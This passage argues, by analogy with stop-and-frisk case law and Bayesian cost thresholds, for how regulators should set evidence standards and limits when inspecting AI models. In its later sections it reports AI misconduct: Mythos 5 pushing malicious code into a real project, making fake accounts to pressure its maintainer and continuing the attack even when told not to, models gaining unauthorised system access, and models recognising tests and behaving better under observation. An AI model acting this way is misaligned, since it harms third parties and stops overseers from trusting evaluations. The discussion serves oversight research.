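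These totals combine strong and weak cases. In *Precinct or Prejudice?*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) separated them by estimating each stop's chance of success. They chose the 760,502 stops from 2008 to 2012 in which the officer suspected illegal possession of a weapon, because it is easy to check whether the officer found one. They built a statistical model from about 300,000 of the stops made in 2009 and 2010. It used only what the officer could have known before the stop, such as the place, the time, the person's appearance and the reasons the officer ticked on a form.

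Goel and his co-authors applied the model to 288,158 later stops, from 2011 and 2012, and its estimates closely matched how often officers found weapons, across the whole range of estimates. Officers found a weapon, usually a knife, in 3% of these stops. The estimated chance of finding one, before the stop, was below 1% in 43% of the stops and below 0.5% in 19%.

The average hit rate is about a tenth of the 30% that McCauliff's judges had in mind. The comparison is rough, because a lawful stop can end without a weapon being found and officers filled in the forms themselves after the stop. But neither problem seems large enough to explain a tenfold gap. Scheindlin found that at least 200,000 of the 4.4 million stops lacked reasonable suspicion, and thought the true number was probably far higher. Her minimum came from an expert who judged the officers' written reasons and accepted some very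 weak ones, such as "furtive movements" in a "high crime area". A stop can therefore pass a verbal test on the basis of reasons that have almost no predictive value.

The same legal standard also covered very different levels of evidence. Goel and colleagues found hit rates below 1% in some public housing and above 30% for stops on public transport in certain precincts. Officers found weapons on 11% of the white people they stopped on this suspicion, 3.6% of the Hispanic people and 2.5% of the Black people. Much of the difference came from where the police made stops, but some remained when the researchers compared people in similar circumstances. Police outside New York also apply the standard unevenly. *Stop and Frisk Around the Country* (Abrams and Goonetilleke, 2025) compared more than 8 million stops in 16 American cities and found that stop rates differed by almost two orders of magnitude,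 much more than crime did.

With a numerical threshold, police in New York could have found half of the weapons by making only the 6% of stops most likely to find one. To find 90% of the weapons, they would have needed to make 58% of the stops. Someone has to decide whether finding the last 10% of the weapons justifies the other 42% of the stops, and a standard stated only in words obscures that decision.

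### How one signal changes the probability

Goel and colleagues note that a 1% hit rate may still be ten or more times the share of ordinary New Yorkers who carry an illegal weapon. An officer's grounds for suspicion can therefore raise the chance of a weapon considerably and still leave it very low. The same is true of evidence for any rare problem, including a dangerous fault in an AI model.

Kerr illustrates this with a puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A taxi is involved in a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of taxis are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says the taxi was blue. The witness would correctly call a blue taxi blue in 12% of cases (80% of 15%) and wrongly call a green taxi blue in 17% (20% of 85%). The chance that the taxi was blue is therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, though most people put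 it at 80%.

Kerr uses the puzzle to warn that numbers mislead people. It is an equally good reason to do the whole calculation, since the error comes from leaving out the share of blue taxis. That share is the base rate, which is how often something is true across all cases before anyone sees a signal. The witness's reliability determines the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the signal appears when the suspicion is true than when it is false. Here it is 80% divided by 20%, or 4.

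Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the two:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p). For the taxi, the odds before the testimony are 15 to 85. Multiplying by 4 gives 60 to 85, which again corresponds to a probability of 41%.

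Suppose that 1 in every 1,000 deployed models has a certain serious fault, and that a monitor flags 90% of the faulty models and 1% of the sound ones, giving it a likelihood ratio of 90. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 90 of the 100 faulty ones and 999 of the 99,900 sound ones. Only about 8% of the 1,089 flagged models would be faulty, even though the monitor has a low error rate on both faulty and sound models.

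Suppose a second signal, such as a type of user complaint, appears in 50% of faulty models and 5% of sound ones, giving it a likelihood ratio of 10. If it is independent of the alert, it will appear in 45 of the 90 faulty models that the monitor flagged and about 50 of the 999 sound ones. The probability of a fault in a model with both signals rises to 45 out of 95, or about 47%.

An inspector who required the 30% probability given by McCauliff's judges could not act on the alert alone. Raising the probability from 1 in 1,000 to 30% takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 430.

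The base rate in these sums describes a class of models, which may seem to conflict with the demand for individualized suspicion. Slobogin (1998), in *Let's Not Bury Terry*, answers that all suspicion depends partly on knowledge of a class. To suspect Terry, McFadden needed both what he saw Terry do and what he had learned in 39 years about how criminals behave. In Slobogin's view, a profile that achieves the required success rate is enough, even though it is based on other people's behaviour.

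### Signals that share a cause

The 47% figure depends on the two signals being independent, which means that complaints are equally common with or without an alert, both among faulty models and among sound ones. Real signals often don't meet this condition. For example, a sound model that writes a lot about computer security may trigger a monitor for harmful content and also alarm its users.

Suppose that for this reason the complaint turns up for 25% of the sound models with an alert, instead of 5%, and still for 50% of the faulty ones. It then appears for 45 faulty models and about 250 sound ones, so the probability of a fault is only 15%. The complaint's likelihood ratio has fallen from 10 to 2, so an inspector who already knows about the alert learns much less from the complaint. If users complain only because they have read about the alert in the news, the complaint adds no evidence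 and the probability stays at 8%.

The inspector should therefore use a likelihood ratio for the second signal that is calculated only from models that have already shown the first. Few people will have that figure. Without it, the cautious course is to ask what could cause both signals in a sound model, and to give the second signal little weight until someone has ruled that cause out.

Selective reporting, an example of the missing information that worried Kerr, distorts the result in a similar way. Suppose a sound model fails each of 100 different tests 1% of the time. If these errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of failing at least one test. Someone who runs all 100 and reports only a single failure seems to have evidence as strong as the alert, with a likelihood ratio of up to 100. But even if every faulty model fails at least one test, the likelihood ratio for failing at least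 one is only 100 divided by 63, or about 1.6. That raises the probability of a fault from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.6 in 1,000.

### When an inspection is worth its cost

An inspector needs more than the probability of a fault to decide whether to inspect. An 8% chance might justify a short check but not one that takes months. To find the threshold, let p be the probability that the model has the fault and C the cost of the inspection step. C should include the developer's costs, such as disruption and the risk of exposing trade secrets or users' data, as well as the inspector's. Let d be the chance that the step finds the fault if there is one, and L the loss that finding it would avoid.

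The inspector pays C in every case. The step saves L only if the model has the fault and the inspector finds it, which happens with probability p × d. On average, then, the step saves p × d × L. It is worth taking when this exceeds C, or in other words when

p > C / (d × L)

Suppose L is $10 million and each step has a 50% chance of finding the fault, so d is 0.5. These figures are also invented. A $50,000 check is then worthwhile once p exceeds 1%, and a $2 million inspection once p exceeds 40%. The table applies these thresholds to the models in the earlier example.

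| Evidence | Probability of a fault | Average saving from a step | $50,000 check | $2 million inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0.1% | $5,000 | No | No |
| Alert only | 8.3% | $413,000 | Yes | No |
| Alert and a complaint that shares its cause | 15.3% | $763,000 | Yes | No |
| Alert and an independent complaint | 47.4% | $2.4 million | Yes | Yes |

An inspector who wrongly treats the two signals as independent will spend $2 million to save an average of $763,000.

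A deeper inspection will usually find more faults, so d should rise with cost. If the $2 million inspection found 90% of faults, a 22% probability of a fault would be enough to justify it. The formula undervalues cheap steps because it ignores what the inspector learns from them. Suppose the $50,000 check never gives a false alarm. If it finds nothing in a model with an alert, the probability of a fault falls from 8.3% to 4.3%, and the inspector has a better reason to stop. The inspector should therefore usually take the cheap step first, even when the evidence already supports the expensive one, unless the delay is dangerous.

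### Several thresholds instead of one

The threshold has to rise with the cost of the step, so no single percentage can be right for both steps in the table. In the formula, the threshold is directly proportional to cost if d and L stay the same. A 1% threshold would trigger $2 million inspections of models that are almost certainly sound, while a 40% threshold would have an inspector ignore an alert that a $50,000 check could resolve.

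Slobogin reached much the same conclusion about police searches without using a cost formula. Under his proportionality principle, the more deeply the police intrude on someone, the stronger their reasons must be. He takes the idea from the balancing test in *Terry* and complains that later courts applied it inconsistently. He sets each level by asking how strong a reason an innocent person would need to hear to accept that the police had acted reasonably. That person would accept a much weaker reason for brief questioning than for an arrest.

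Slobogin proposes four levels of certainty and gives each a rough number. The last column of the table, which is not his, shows what a step would have to cost for the formula to give the same threshold under the invented values of d and L.

| Slobogin's standard | Certainty | Police actions it would cover | Equivalent cost of an AI inspection step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 5–10% | Most questioning; regulatory inspections of homes and businesses | $250,000–$500,000 |
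| Reasonable suspicion | 20–30% | Short stops; pat-downs | $1 million–$1.5 million |
| Probable cause | About 50% | Prolonged stops | $2.5 million |
| Clear and convincing | About 75% | Arrests; searches of houses, car interiors and luggage | $3.75 million |

He thus puts regulatory inspections of businesses, which most resemble AI audits, on the lowest level. On his view, an ordinary inspection of an AI company would need less evidence than a police stop. For arrests and house searches, he would require police to have stronger evidence than current law does.

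In *The Fourth Amendment's Hidden Intrusion Doctrine*, Abelson (2025) argues that courts already follow something like this principle without admitting it. In her reading, the Supreme Court has demanded stronger evidence to search a home than a car, although it calls the standard "probable cause" in both cases. She proposes that courts do this openly, under a "graduated probable cause" standard.

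Her main example is Alonzo Sawyer, whom police arrested in 2022 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to pictures of a man who had assaulted a bus driver. They held him for about a week. They searched the house where he had been staying and spoke to his relatives only after the arrest. They found none of the attacker's clothes, and the relatives confirmed his alibi. Abelson suggests that the match might have justified a request for Sawyer's phone records but not his arrest. Similarly, an AI inspector with a single alert has grounds for a minor check, whose result can then support or rule out a more intrusive one.

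Critics think such scales leave too much discretion to whoever applies them. The law professor Anthony Amsterdam warned in 1974 that a sliding scale would turn the Fourth Amendment into "one immense Rorschach blot", in which every judge would see something different. Slobogin concedes that this criticism has "considerable punch". A regulator could partly address it by publishing four or five inspection steps with a fixed minimum probability for each, so that staff would not have to work out a new threshold for every model.

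In the formula, a larger L lowers the threshold, which conflicts with Slobogin's view. He has argued that the seriousness of a crime should not, by itself, change how certain the police must be, because it does not lessen what the state owes its citizens. Other legal scholars, including William Stuntz, wanted judges to take differences among crimes into account, and the formula is consistent with their view. Slobogin's reason is weaker when the suspect is software, although the developer and users still have interests that belong in C.

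### Unknown losses and unknown base rates

The main weakness of this calculation is that nobody knows L or the base rate well for AI models. If a fault would cost $1 million, the $50,000 check is worthwhile only when the probability of a fault is at least 10%, and the $2 million inspection is never worthwhile. If a fault would cost $100 million, the threshold for the check falls to 0.1%, which is the base rate in the example, so even a model with no signal against it would reach the threshold. At $4 billion, such a model would also reach the threshold for the $2 million inspection. An official who assumes a large enough loss can therefore justify any inspection without evidence against the model.

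An error in the base rate matters just as much. If 1 in 100 models had the fault, the alert alone would give a probability of 48%, enough to justify the $2 million inspection. If 1 in 10,000 had it, the same alert would give 0.9%, too low to justify even the $50,000 check. Reasonable people may find either rate plausible, since nobody has counted how many models have the fault. The likelihood ratio is uncertain too, because few monitoring methods have been evaluated in live use.

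An inspector can at least find out whether the uncertainty matters in a given case by repeating the calculation with the lowest and highest values that informed people would defend. If the check is worthwhile across that range, the inspector can go ahead without settling on a figure. If the answer changes, the inspector should say which assumption it depends on, so that the developer can contest it.

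Better figures could come from the inspections. Goel and his co-authors could measure the quality of New York's stops only because officers had recorded the suspected crime, their reasons and the outcome of each stop. An AI regulator could require the same record for every inspection, and have inspectors write down beforehand their estimate of the probability of finding a fault. After a few hundred inspections, the regulator could check whether inspectors who wrote "10%" found a fault about one time in ten.

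Such records would cover only the models that someone had already found suspicious. Goel and colleagues faced the same limit because they trained their model on data about people whom officers had stopped, and they warned that its estimates might not hold for the general population. A regulator would also have to examine some randomly chosen models to learn the base rate. Neither kind of inspection would reveal much about L, because the largest losses are too rare to average. A regulator would have to choose values of L for different kinds of harm and publish them before any particular model came under suspicion.

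## What an auditor may do once the threshold is met

An auditor with enough evidence for an inspection step still needs to know how long it may last and how much it may cover. In *Terry*, the Supreme Court accepted weaker evidence only for a narrower intrusion. Its later decisions on police stops worked out how narrow the intrusion has to be.

### When a stop ends and when it can go further

In *Florida v. Royer* (1983), detectives at Miami airport suspected a traveller of carrying drugs. Over about 15 minutes, they kept his ticket and driving licence, took him to a small room and fetched his checked luggage without asking him. Four justices concluded in the leading opinion that the detectives had in effect arrested him before they had probable cause, and a fifth agreed that they had gone too far. The four wrote that a stop may last no longer than its purpose requires, and that officers should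 use the least intrusive means reasonably available. A drug-detection dog could quickly have cleared him or given the detectives grounds to arrest him.

In *United States v. Place*, decided the same year, federal agents did use a dog, but they held a traveller's bags for 90 minutes before the dog sniffed them. They had known when his flight would land and could have had the dog waiting. The Court ruled that they had held the bags too long but declined to set a maximum time. Two years later, in *United States v. Sharpe*, it accepted a 20-minute stop because the police had worked diligently and the driver had caused much of the delay by not pulling over.

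The strictest ruling on time concerned a much shorter delay. In *Rodriguez v. United States*, Ginsburg (2015) wrote for the Court about a Nebraska officer who stopped a car that had drifted onto the shoulder of a highway for a second or two. After completing the traffic stop, the officer asked to walk his dog around the car. The driver refused, and the officer detained him until the dog had sniffed the car. This added seven or eight minutes, which the lower court had considered short enough to allow, as White explains in the *Tennessee Law Review*.

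The Supreme Court reversed. According to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, the key step was Ginsburg's definition of the stop's "mission" as dealing with the traffic violation and related safety concerns. Looking for drugs was a different mission and needed its own reasonable suspicion. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to consider whether the officer had that suspicion.

A stop ends when the officers have completed the task that justified it or no longer have grounds for suspicion. They may continue it if new facts support a further suspicion, and may make an arrest if the facts amount to probable cause.

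The Court has limited the scope of searches in a similar way. In *Minnesota v. Dickerson* (1993), an officer frisking a man for weapons felt a small lump in his pocket. The officer knew it was not a weapon, but he squeezed and slid it until he concluded it was crack cocaine. The Court held that he had gone beyond a frisk. He could have seized the drug only if its identity had been obvious when he first touched the lump.

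In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), police entered an apartment because someone had fired a bullet through its floor. One officer suspected that the expensive stereo equipment was stolen, so he moved a turntable to read its serial number. The Court held that he could note any number already in view, but that moving the turntable was a new search that required probable cause.

An AI inspection could go beyond what justified it, as the stop in *Royer* did. If a regulator asks a developer to withhold an update while it investigates a complaint, and then takes four months, it has in practice suspended the product without producing the evidence that a suspension should require.

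### Inspection steps for a model

Farley and Lansang give a hypothetical example of an inspection that deepens in stages. An insurer uses an AI system to set its prices, and customers complain that the prices are too high. An auditor, guided by the complaints, submits test applications and finds that people in certain parts of town consistently receive higher quotes. The auditor can confirm this pattern from outside but needs access to the insurer's systems to explain it. Once inside, the auditor finds that the cause is old data from a time when more young drivers lived in those areas.

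Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish several levels of access:

- Black-box access can include the model's written reasoning as well as its outputs, and the ability to switch off the filters around it.
- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal activity, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Evaluators can also train the model further on their own data.
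- White-box access opens the model's internal activity fully and lets evaluators change it.

Deeper access helps evaluators find dangerous abilities they would otherwise miss, but it also makes the model easier to copy or steal. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant jumps in capability and white-box access for the largest ones. These criteria concern how capable a model is, but an inspection rule would also have to consider how strong the evidence against the model is.

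Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they provide. An audit at their lowest level lasts a few weeks to a few months and costs, by their very rough estimate, $300,000 to $600,000. The auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust and cannot detect deliberate concealment. At the next level, auditors spend months repeating some of the company's tests, reading its records and interviewing its staff, which costs $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year, and in January 2026 the researchers judged that neither was feasible yet.

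With the invented values used earlier for the loss and the chance of finding the fault, the cost formula would require the probability of a fault to be at least 6 to 12% for the cheapest of these audits and 20% for the next cheapest. The single alert in the earlier example gave a probability of only 8%, so an inspection based on one warning sign will usually have to be smaller than a full audit.

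The table lists seven inspection steps, roughly from least to most intrusive. The last column is a proposal based on the standards of evidence in police law.

| Inspection step | What it can reveal | What it exposes | Evidence that should open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions to the developer | Whether the developer knows of the problem and can explain it | Staff time; some internal information | One specific signal about this model |
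| Querying the live model | Whether the reported behaviour happens again in the product customers use | Little that a customer could not see | None for ordinary public use; one specific signal for special accounts or higher usage limits |
| Records and logs | What the model did in real use; what the developer knew | Users' conversations; internal reports | Reasonable suspicion, for the relevant product and dates |
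| Staff interviews | Differences between written policy and actual practice | Employees' confidences; unwritten technical knowledge | Reasonable suspicion, plus a question that the records leave open |
| Testing without safeguards | What the model can do if its filters fail | Harmful outputs; weaknesses in the filters | Reasonable suspicion of a serious danger that tests of the live product cannot settle |
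| Access to weights and internal activity | Hidden behaviour and its possible causes | Design secrets; information that could help someone copy the model | Evidence close to probable cause, after cheaper steps have failed to settle the question |
| Suspension | Little about the fault, but it stops further harm | Customers' access to the service; the developer's income | Probable cause to believe that continued use will do serious harm |

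An inspector needs no suspicion to use a public product, just as McFadden needed none to watch from a store entrance. But Charnock and colleagues note that a public product's filters can hide what the model is capable of, and that its usage caps may prevent evaluators from running enough tests for a reliable result.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the information auditors use into four kinds: structural, such as policies and organisation charts; procedural, such as internal reports and system documentation; operational, such as interviews and incident records; and technical, such as logs and code. Technical information gives auditors stronger evidence but creates greater security risks. An auditor can often begin with policies and reports, and ask for logs only if those don't answer the question.

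An inspector can use logs to see what a model did, but only by searching the right ones. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of records containing a fourth. The company then ran a coarse scan over about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity.

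Anthropic was searching its own records, but an outside auditor would need a strong justification to search users' conversations as widely. A two-stage search would help, because the closer review in Anthropic's search covered less than 2% of the records.

An auditor can take the deepest technical steps without the developer handing over the model. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let evaluators study the model's internal activity while its weights stay on the developer's servers. Evaluators can also work on the developer's premises.

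### Four limits on an inspection

An audit rule could include four limits from the police cases. The auditor would put the question in writing, work within a time limit, use only data relevant to that question, and follow a rule for handling unrelated findings.

The written question limits how long an inspection may last, as the "mission" of a stop does in *Rodriguez*. In the earlier example of the accounting firm's coding agent, the question could be "Does this version switch off its command log and then deny having changed any settings?" Everyone involved can tell when an inspector has answered that. A question such as "Is this model safe?" has no clear point at which it is answered, so it would justify an inspection of any length.

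The Supreme Court has declined to fix a maximum time for stops, but a regulator could set one for each inspection step. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with two Claude models released in 2025. In their view, evaluators with three weeks or less often find only obvious weaknesses, because they usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But longer evaluations take up more of the developer's staff time, and the developer may change the model before the evaluators finish.

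*Place* suggests a way to ease this conflict. Inspectors should have their tests, secure accounts and confidentiality terms ready before the inspection period starts, so that they can spend it examining the model. When the time runs out, they should either close the question or state which new facts justify continuing. The question remaining open should not count as a new fact, because that would justify extending every inconclusive inspection.

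The regulator would limit the inspector's access to data for the model version, product, dates and types of record that bear on the question. Charnock and colleagues describe suitable controls from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what each evaluator needs, and a record of every file opened. A reviewer can later use that record to check whether the inspector stayed within the limits, which is much harder to check after a frisk.

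Brundage and colleagues are wary of narrow audits because important problems may emerge only once an audit is under way, and because a company can technically meet a commitment while critical risks remain unexamined. They want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as they go. The objection is serious because the evidence that justifies an inspection may point to the wrong fault.

A rule for unrelated findings modelled on *Hicks* would address much of this concern. Suppose an inspector checking the coding agent's logs sees signs that the agent also copies customers' passwords. The inspector may record what is already in view and use it as evidence for a second written question, but may not open more files to investigate the copying until the evidence meets the threshold for opening them. *Hicks* required probable cause to move the turntable, but reasonable suspicion should be enough to look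 at another set of business records. The rule would still cause some delay, so it needs an exception for immediate danger.

### The replay of the Mythos 5 test

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published an investigation that came close to a narrow follow-up inspection. It concerned a July cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI's *Incident Report* says that such tests ran with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions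 in nine of 43 runs.

During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether this mistake explained what the model did. Models working on long tasks periodically summarise their earlier work and continue from the summary. The researchers produced such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was using the real internet.

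They let the model continue from the altered summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator supplied the results of its actions so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. So missing information about the maintainer was not enough to explain the attack.

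Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it continue its task. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file that any human programmer who uses an AI assistant might have. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more such invalid reasons than any other model they compared, and all of those reasons supported the idea that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers suspect that training which rewards finishing tasks is responsible, but they describe their evidence as indirect because they lacked details of how Anthropic trained the model.

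Six of the seven models in this part of the study, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in circumstances where they had answered that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

The replay shows that an inspector can learn a lot from a narrow question. The researchers used the model's full written reasoning and a version of the model without its cybersecurity safeguards. Charnock and colleagues class both as black-box access, so an inspector could run a similar study without seeing the weights.

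Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 0 to 8%. A suspicion-based rule would not have allowed all of this useful research. An inspector would have had separate grounds to examine OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took unsanctioned actions in the July incident. For models with no such record, the findings about Mythos 5 would have provided context but not grounds for examination.

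### Why a short clean test is weak evidence

The results from the 100 scenarios also show that a short test can miss rare behavior. If every run is independent, an inspector would need only five runs to have a 99% chance of seeing Mythos 5 attempt the attack. Claude Opus 5 attempted it in 1% of runs, so an inspector who ran 20 would have an 82% chance of seeing no attempts.

Rarer faults require much longer tests. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a fault which appears in one task in every 1,000. A model with the fault would show no sign of it in a 300-task test 74% of the time, so a clean result lowers the probability only from 30% to 24%. A clean result on 3,000 tasks would lower it to about 2%. If the model does have the fault and handles a million tasks a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day.

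This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. Suppose that a faulty model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and that it recognises nine test tasks in ten. A test of 3,000 tasks then provides no more evidence than one of 300, and a clean result again leaves the probability at 24%. If the model recognises every test task, a clean result on a test of any length provides no evidence.

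Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often models recognised that the 100 scenarios tested alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs. But when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. Newer Anthropic models suspected a test much more often and misbehaved less. The researchers could not determine whether those models were better behaved or just better at recognising tests.

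Models may also detect that their surroundings are artificial. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's output described the results of its actions as fabricated, so the researchers left it out of the replay. This awareness can distort a test in the opposite direction, because a model may attack more readily when it treats the target as unreal. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence. In July, Mythos 5 attacked a real person it had described as simulated. An inspector should therefore give more weight to a bad result from a short test than to a clean one.

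One reply is that deeper access makes up for these weaknesses. Evaluators with white-box access can examine a model's internal activity for patterns associated with lying, and modify the model to bring out behaviour that ordinary questioning misses. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors use a model's internals to investigate whether it is deliberately underperforming. Even access to a model's written reasoning helps a great deal. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the July incident without it.

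However, deeper access only partly solves the problem. The model under investigation writes the reasoning itself, and the researchers know of no clear way to verify it. The gap between Mythos 5's 2% and 45% also suggests that a model may be able to recognise a test without mentioning it. White-box methods don't depend on what the model writes, but they carry the greatest risk of theft, and an inspector who finds an unusual internal pattern must still show that it affects the model's behaviour.

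Logs from real use avoid much of the problem because they record real work and may cover far more tasks than any test. They are an imperfect record of natural behaviour, since some models generate statements that they are in a simulation even in ordinary use. Searching them also intrudes on users' privacy. But if an auditor suspects a rare fault and a short test has found nothing, a restricted search of the logs will often be more informative than a longer test of the same kind.

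## Who decides, who reviews the decision, and whether action is compulsory

The limits on an inspection depend on who decides to open it and who can later object. In a police stop, one officer judges the evidence and acts on it, usually within minutes and without asking anyone.

### A judge looks afterwards, and rarely

Warren let the officer decide alone, provided a court could examine the decision later. In his opinion, reprinted in Oregon State University's *Exceptions to the Warrants Rule*, he wrote that the Fourth Amendment means something only if police conduct at some point faces the "neutral scrutiny of a judge".

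A judge usually reviews a stop only when the police have found something. Prosecutors charge the person, the defence asks the court to exclude the evidence, and the judge considers whether the officer had enough reason for the stop. Someone the police search and release has no trial at which to object, and a lawsuit over a few minutes' delay is seldom worth its cost. In New York, about 3.9 million stops between 2004 and 2012 ended without an arrest or a summons, so no criminal court had reason to review them.

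Judges therefore see a misleading sample, in which the officer's suspicion nearly always turned out to be right. In *Terry*, for example, McFadden also patted down Katz, who had no weapon and faced no weapons charge, so Katz never came before the Supreme Court.

Class actions can bring some of the hidden stops before a court, but slowly. In *Floyd v. City of New York*, Scheindlin (2013) examined 19 stops individually after a nine-week trial. In seven, no officer testified, because either nobody could identify the officers or the officers disputed that the stop had happened. She ruled that the stop and the frisk were both unlawful in nine cases, that only the frisk was unlawful in five more, and that the plaintiffs had not proved their claims in the other five. She called judging a stop in hindsight "an imperfect procedure".

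### Why an audit cannot simply exclude the evidence

Warren gave two reasons for excluding evidence from unlawful stops. The rule discourages unlawful searches, and it keeps courts from taking part in them.

The rule that excludes evidence from an unlawful search has no obvious counterpart in an audit, where the purpose is to find a fault and fix it. If an inspector opened a developer's logs on a hunch and discovered that a medical chatbot was revealing patients' records to strangers, nobody would want the regulator to ignore the discovery and let the leak continue.

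A regulator could adopt a weaker version, under which the developer must repair the fault but the regulator may not use evidence from an improper inspection to fine the developer. This would discourage an inspector who hoped to impose a fine, but not one who only wanted to look around. Warren conceded the same gap in the police rule.

The main checks on an audit therefore have to happen before it starts. Warren wrote that police must still get a judge's approval first "whenever practicable", and an AI inspector can usually wait a day for a second opinion.

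### How the standard loosened

In Terry v. Ohio, Chief Justice Warren told judges to give "due weight" to the inferences an officer draws from experience. Detective McFadden, the officer in that case, had decades of practice, but later courts gave similar weight to the inferences of officers whose accuracy nobody had measured.

New York police officers ticked "furtive movements" on about 42% of their stop forms and "high crime area" on about 55%. One officer testified that furtive movements could include changing direction, looking over one's shoulder, adjusting a belt or stuttering. Another described people on benches outside a building who bend down and quickly stand up. Scheindlin found that the share of forms naming no specific suspected crime rose from 1% in 2004 to 36% in 2009. Commanders pressed officers to make more stops, and supervisors reviewed officers' productivity without checking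 whether the facts justified each stop.

The Supreme Court also held unanimously, in *Whren v. United States* (1996), that an officer's motive for stopping a particular person does not matter under the Fourth Amendment if the facts justify the stop. Plainclothes drug officers in Washington had noticed young men in a truck that waited unusually long at a stop sign. The officers pulled it over after it turned without signalling and sped away, and they saw crack cocaine inside. The defendants argued that the traffic offence was a pretext for a drug investigation. *Whren* concerned probable cause, but Scheindlin quotes a federal appeals court that applied the same principle to reasonable suspicion.

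This spares judges from guessing at motives. But almost every driver breaks some traffic rule, so police can find a lawful reason to stop nearly anyone. Almost every AI model likewise fails some test, and an official could use a trivial failure as a pretext for investigating a company the government dislikes. An audit rule should therefore require the inspector to explain why this model needs attention when others with the same failure do not.

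Under *Whren*, complaints about racial discrimination fall under a different part of the Constitution, the guarantee of equal protection, which the plaintiffs in *Floyd* relied on. Black people made up 23% of New York's population in 2010 but 52% of those stopped over the whole period. The city answered that the racial make-up of the people stopped should match that of crime suspects. Scheindlin rejected this comparison because the people stopped were overwhelmingly innocent, and nothing suggested that innocent people in an area have the same racial make-up as its criminals.

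She relied instead on an analysis that accounted for local crime rates. Police still made more stops where more Black and Hispanic people lived. Officers seized weapons in 1.0% of stops of Black people and 1.4% of stops of white people. Other things being equal, the odds that a stop led to any further enforcement were 8% lower when the person was Black. She concluded that police were probably stopping Black people on weaker evidence. She also concluded that the department had an unwritten policy of targeting "the right people", and that this amounted to racial profiling.

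A regulator could compare its inspections of different developers in the same way. If inspections of one company's models find faults much less often than inspections of other companies' models, the inspectors may have been acting on weaker evidence against that company.

### The case for flexible judgement

Defenders of a loose standard argue that nobody can write a complete list of suspicious facts. The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in *Terry* that "No judicial opinion can comprehend the protean variety of the street encounter". The argument applies at least as well to AI models, which can fail in ways nobody has seen before. Scheindlin also acknowledged that a judge with time to reflect is in a very different position from an officer who has to decide in a split second.

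Some evidence suggests that officers' judgement about whom to stop is informative. Police stops fell sharply in 2020, during the pandemic and the protests over the killing of George Floyd. *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?* finds that hit rates generally rose, which suggests that officers first gave up the stops least likely to produce a hit.

*Thirty-Second Report* (Denerstein, 2026), by the lawyer whom the *Floyd* court appointed to monitor the New York police, reviews 405 stops from the last quarter of 2025. Of the stops her team judged lawful, 38% ended in an arrest, compared with 5% of those it judged unlawful. Her reviewers may have known how each stop ended, which could have influenced their judgments, but the gap is large.

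New York also made its officers more careful about whom they stopped without changing the legal standard. In March 2013 the police department suddenly ordered officers to give their supervisors a written account of their reasons for each stop at the end of the shift. Mummolo's *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* compares records of more than three million stops from before and after the order. The share of stops that produced evidence of the suspected crime rose sharply and immediately. Officers told Mummolo that they had become more cautious because they expected closer scrutiny, and one thought that commanders were "trying to find a reason to penalize" them.

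Mummolo found no discernible change in violent crime, although police may have recovered fewer weapons in the following months and years. Written reasons reduced the number of bad stops, but he found no evidence that the order ended racial disparities in hit rates, and modest evidence that hit rates improved most in whiter neighbourhoods.

### Permission and duty

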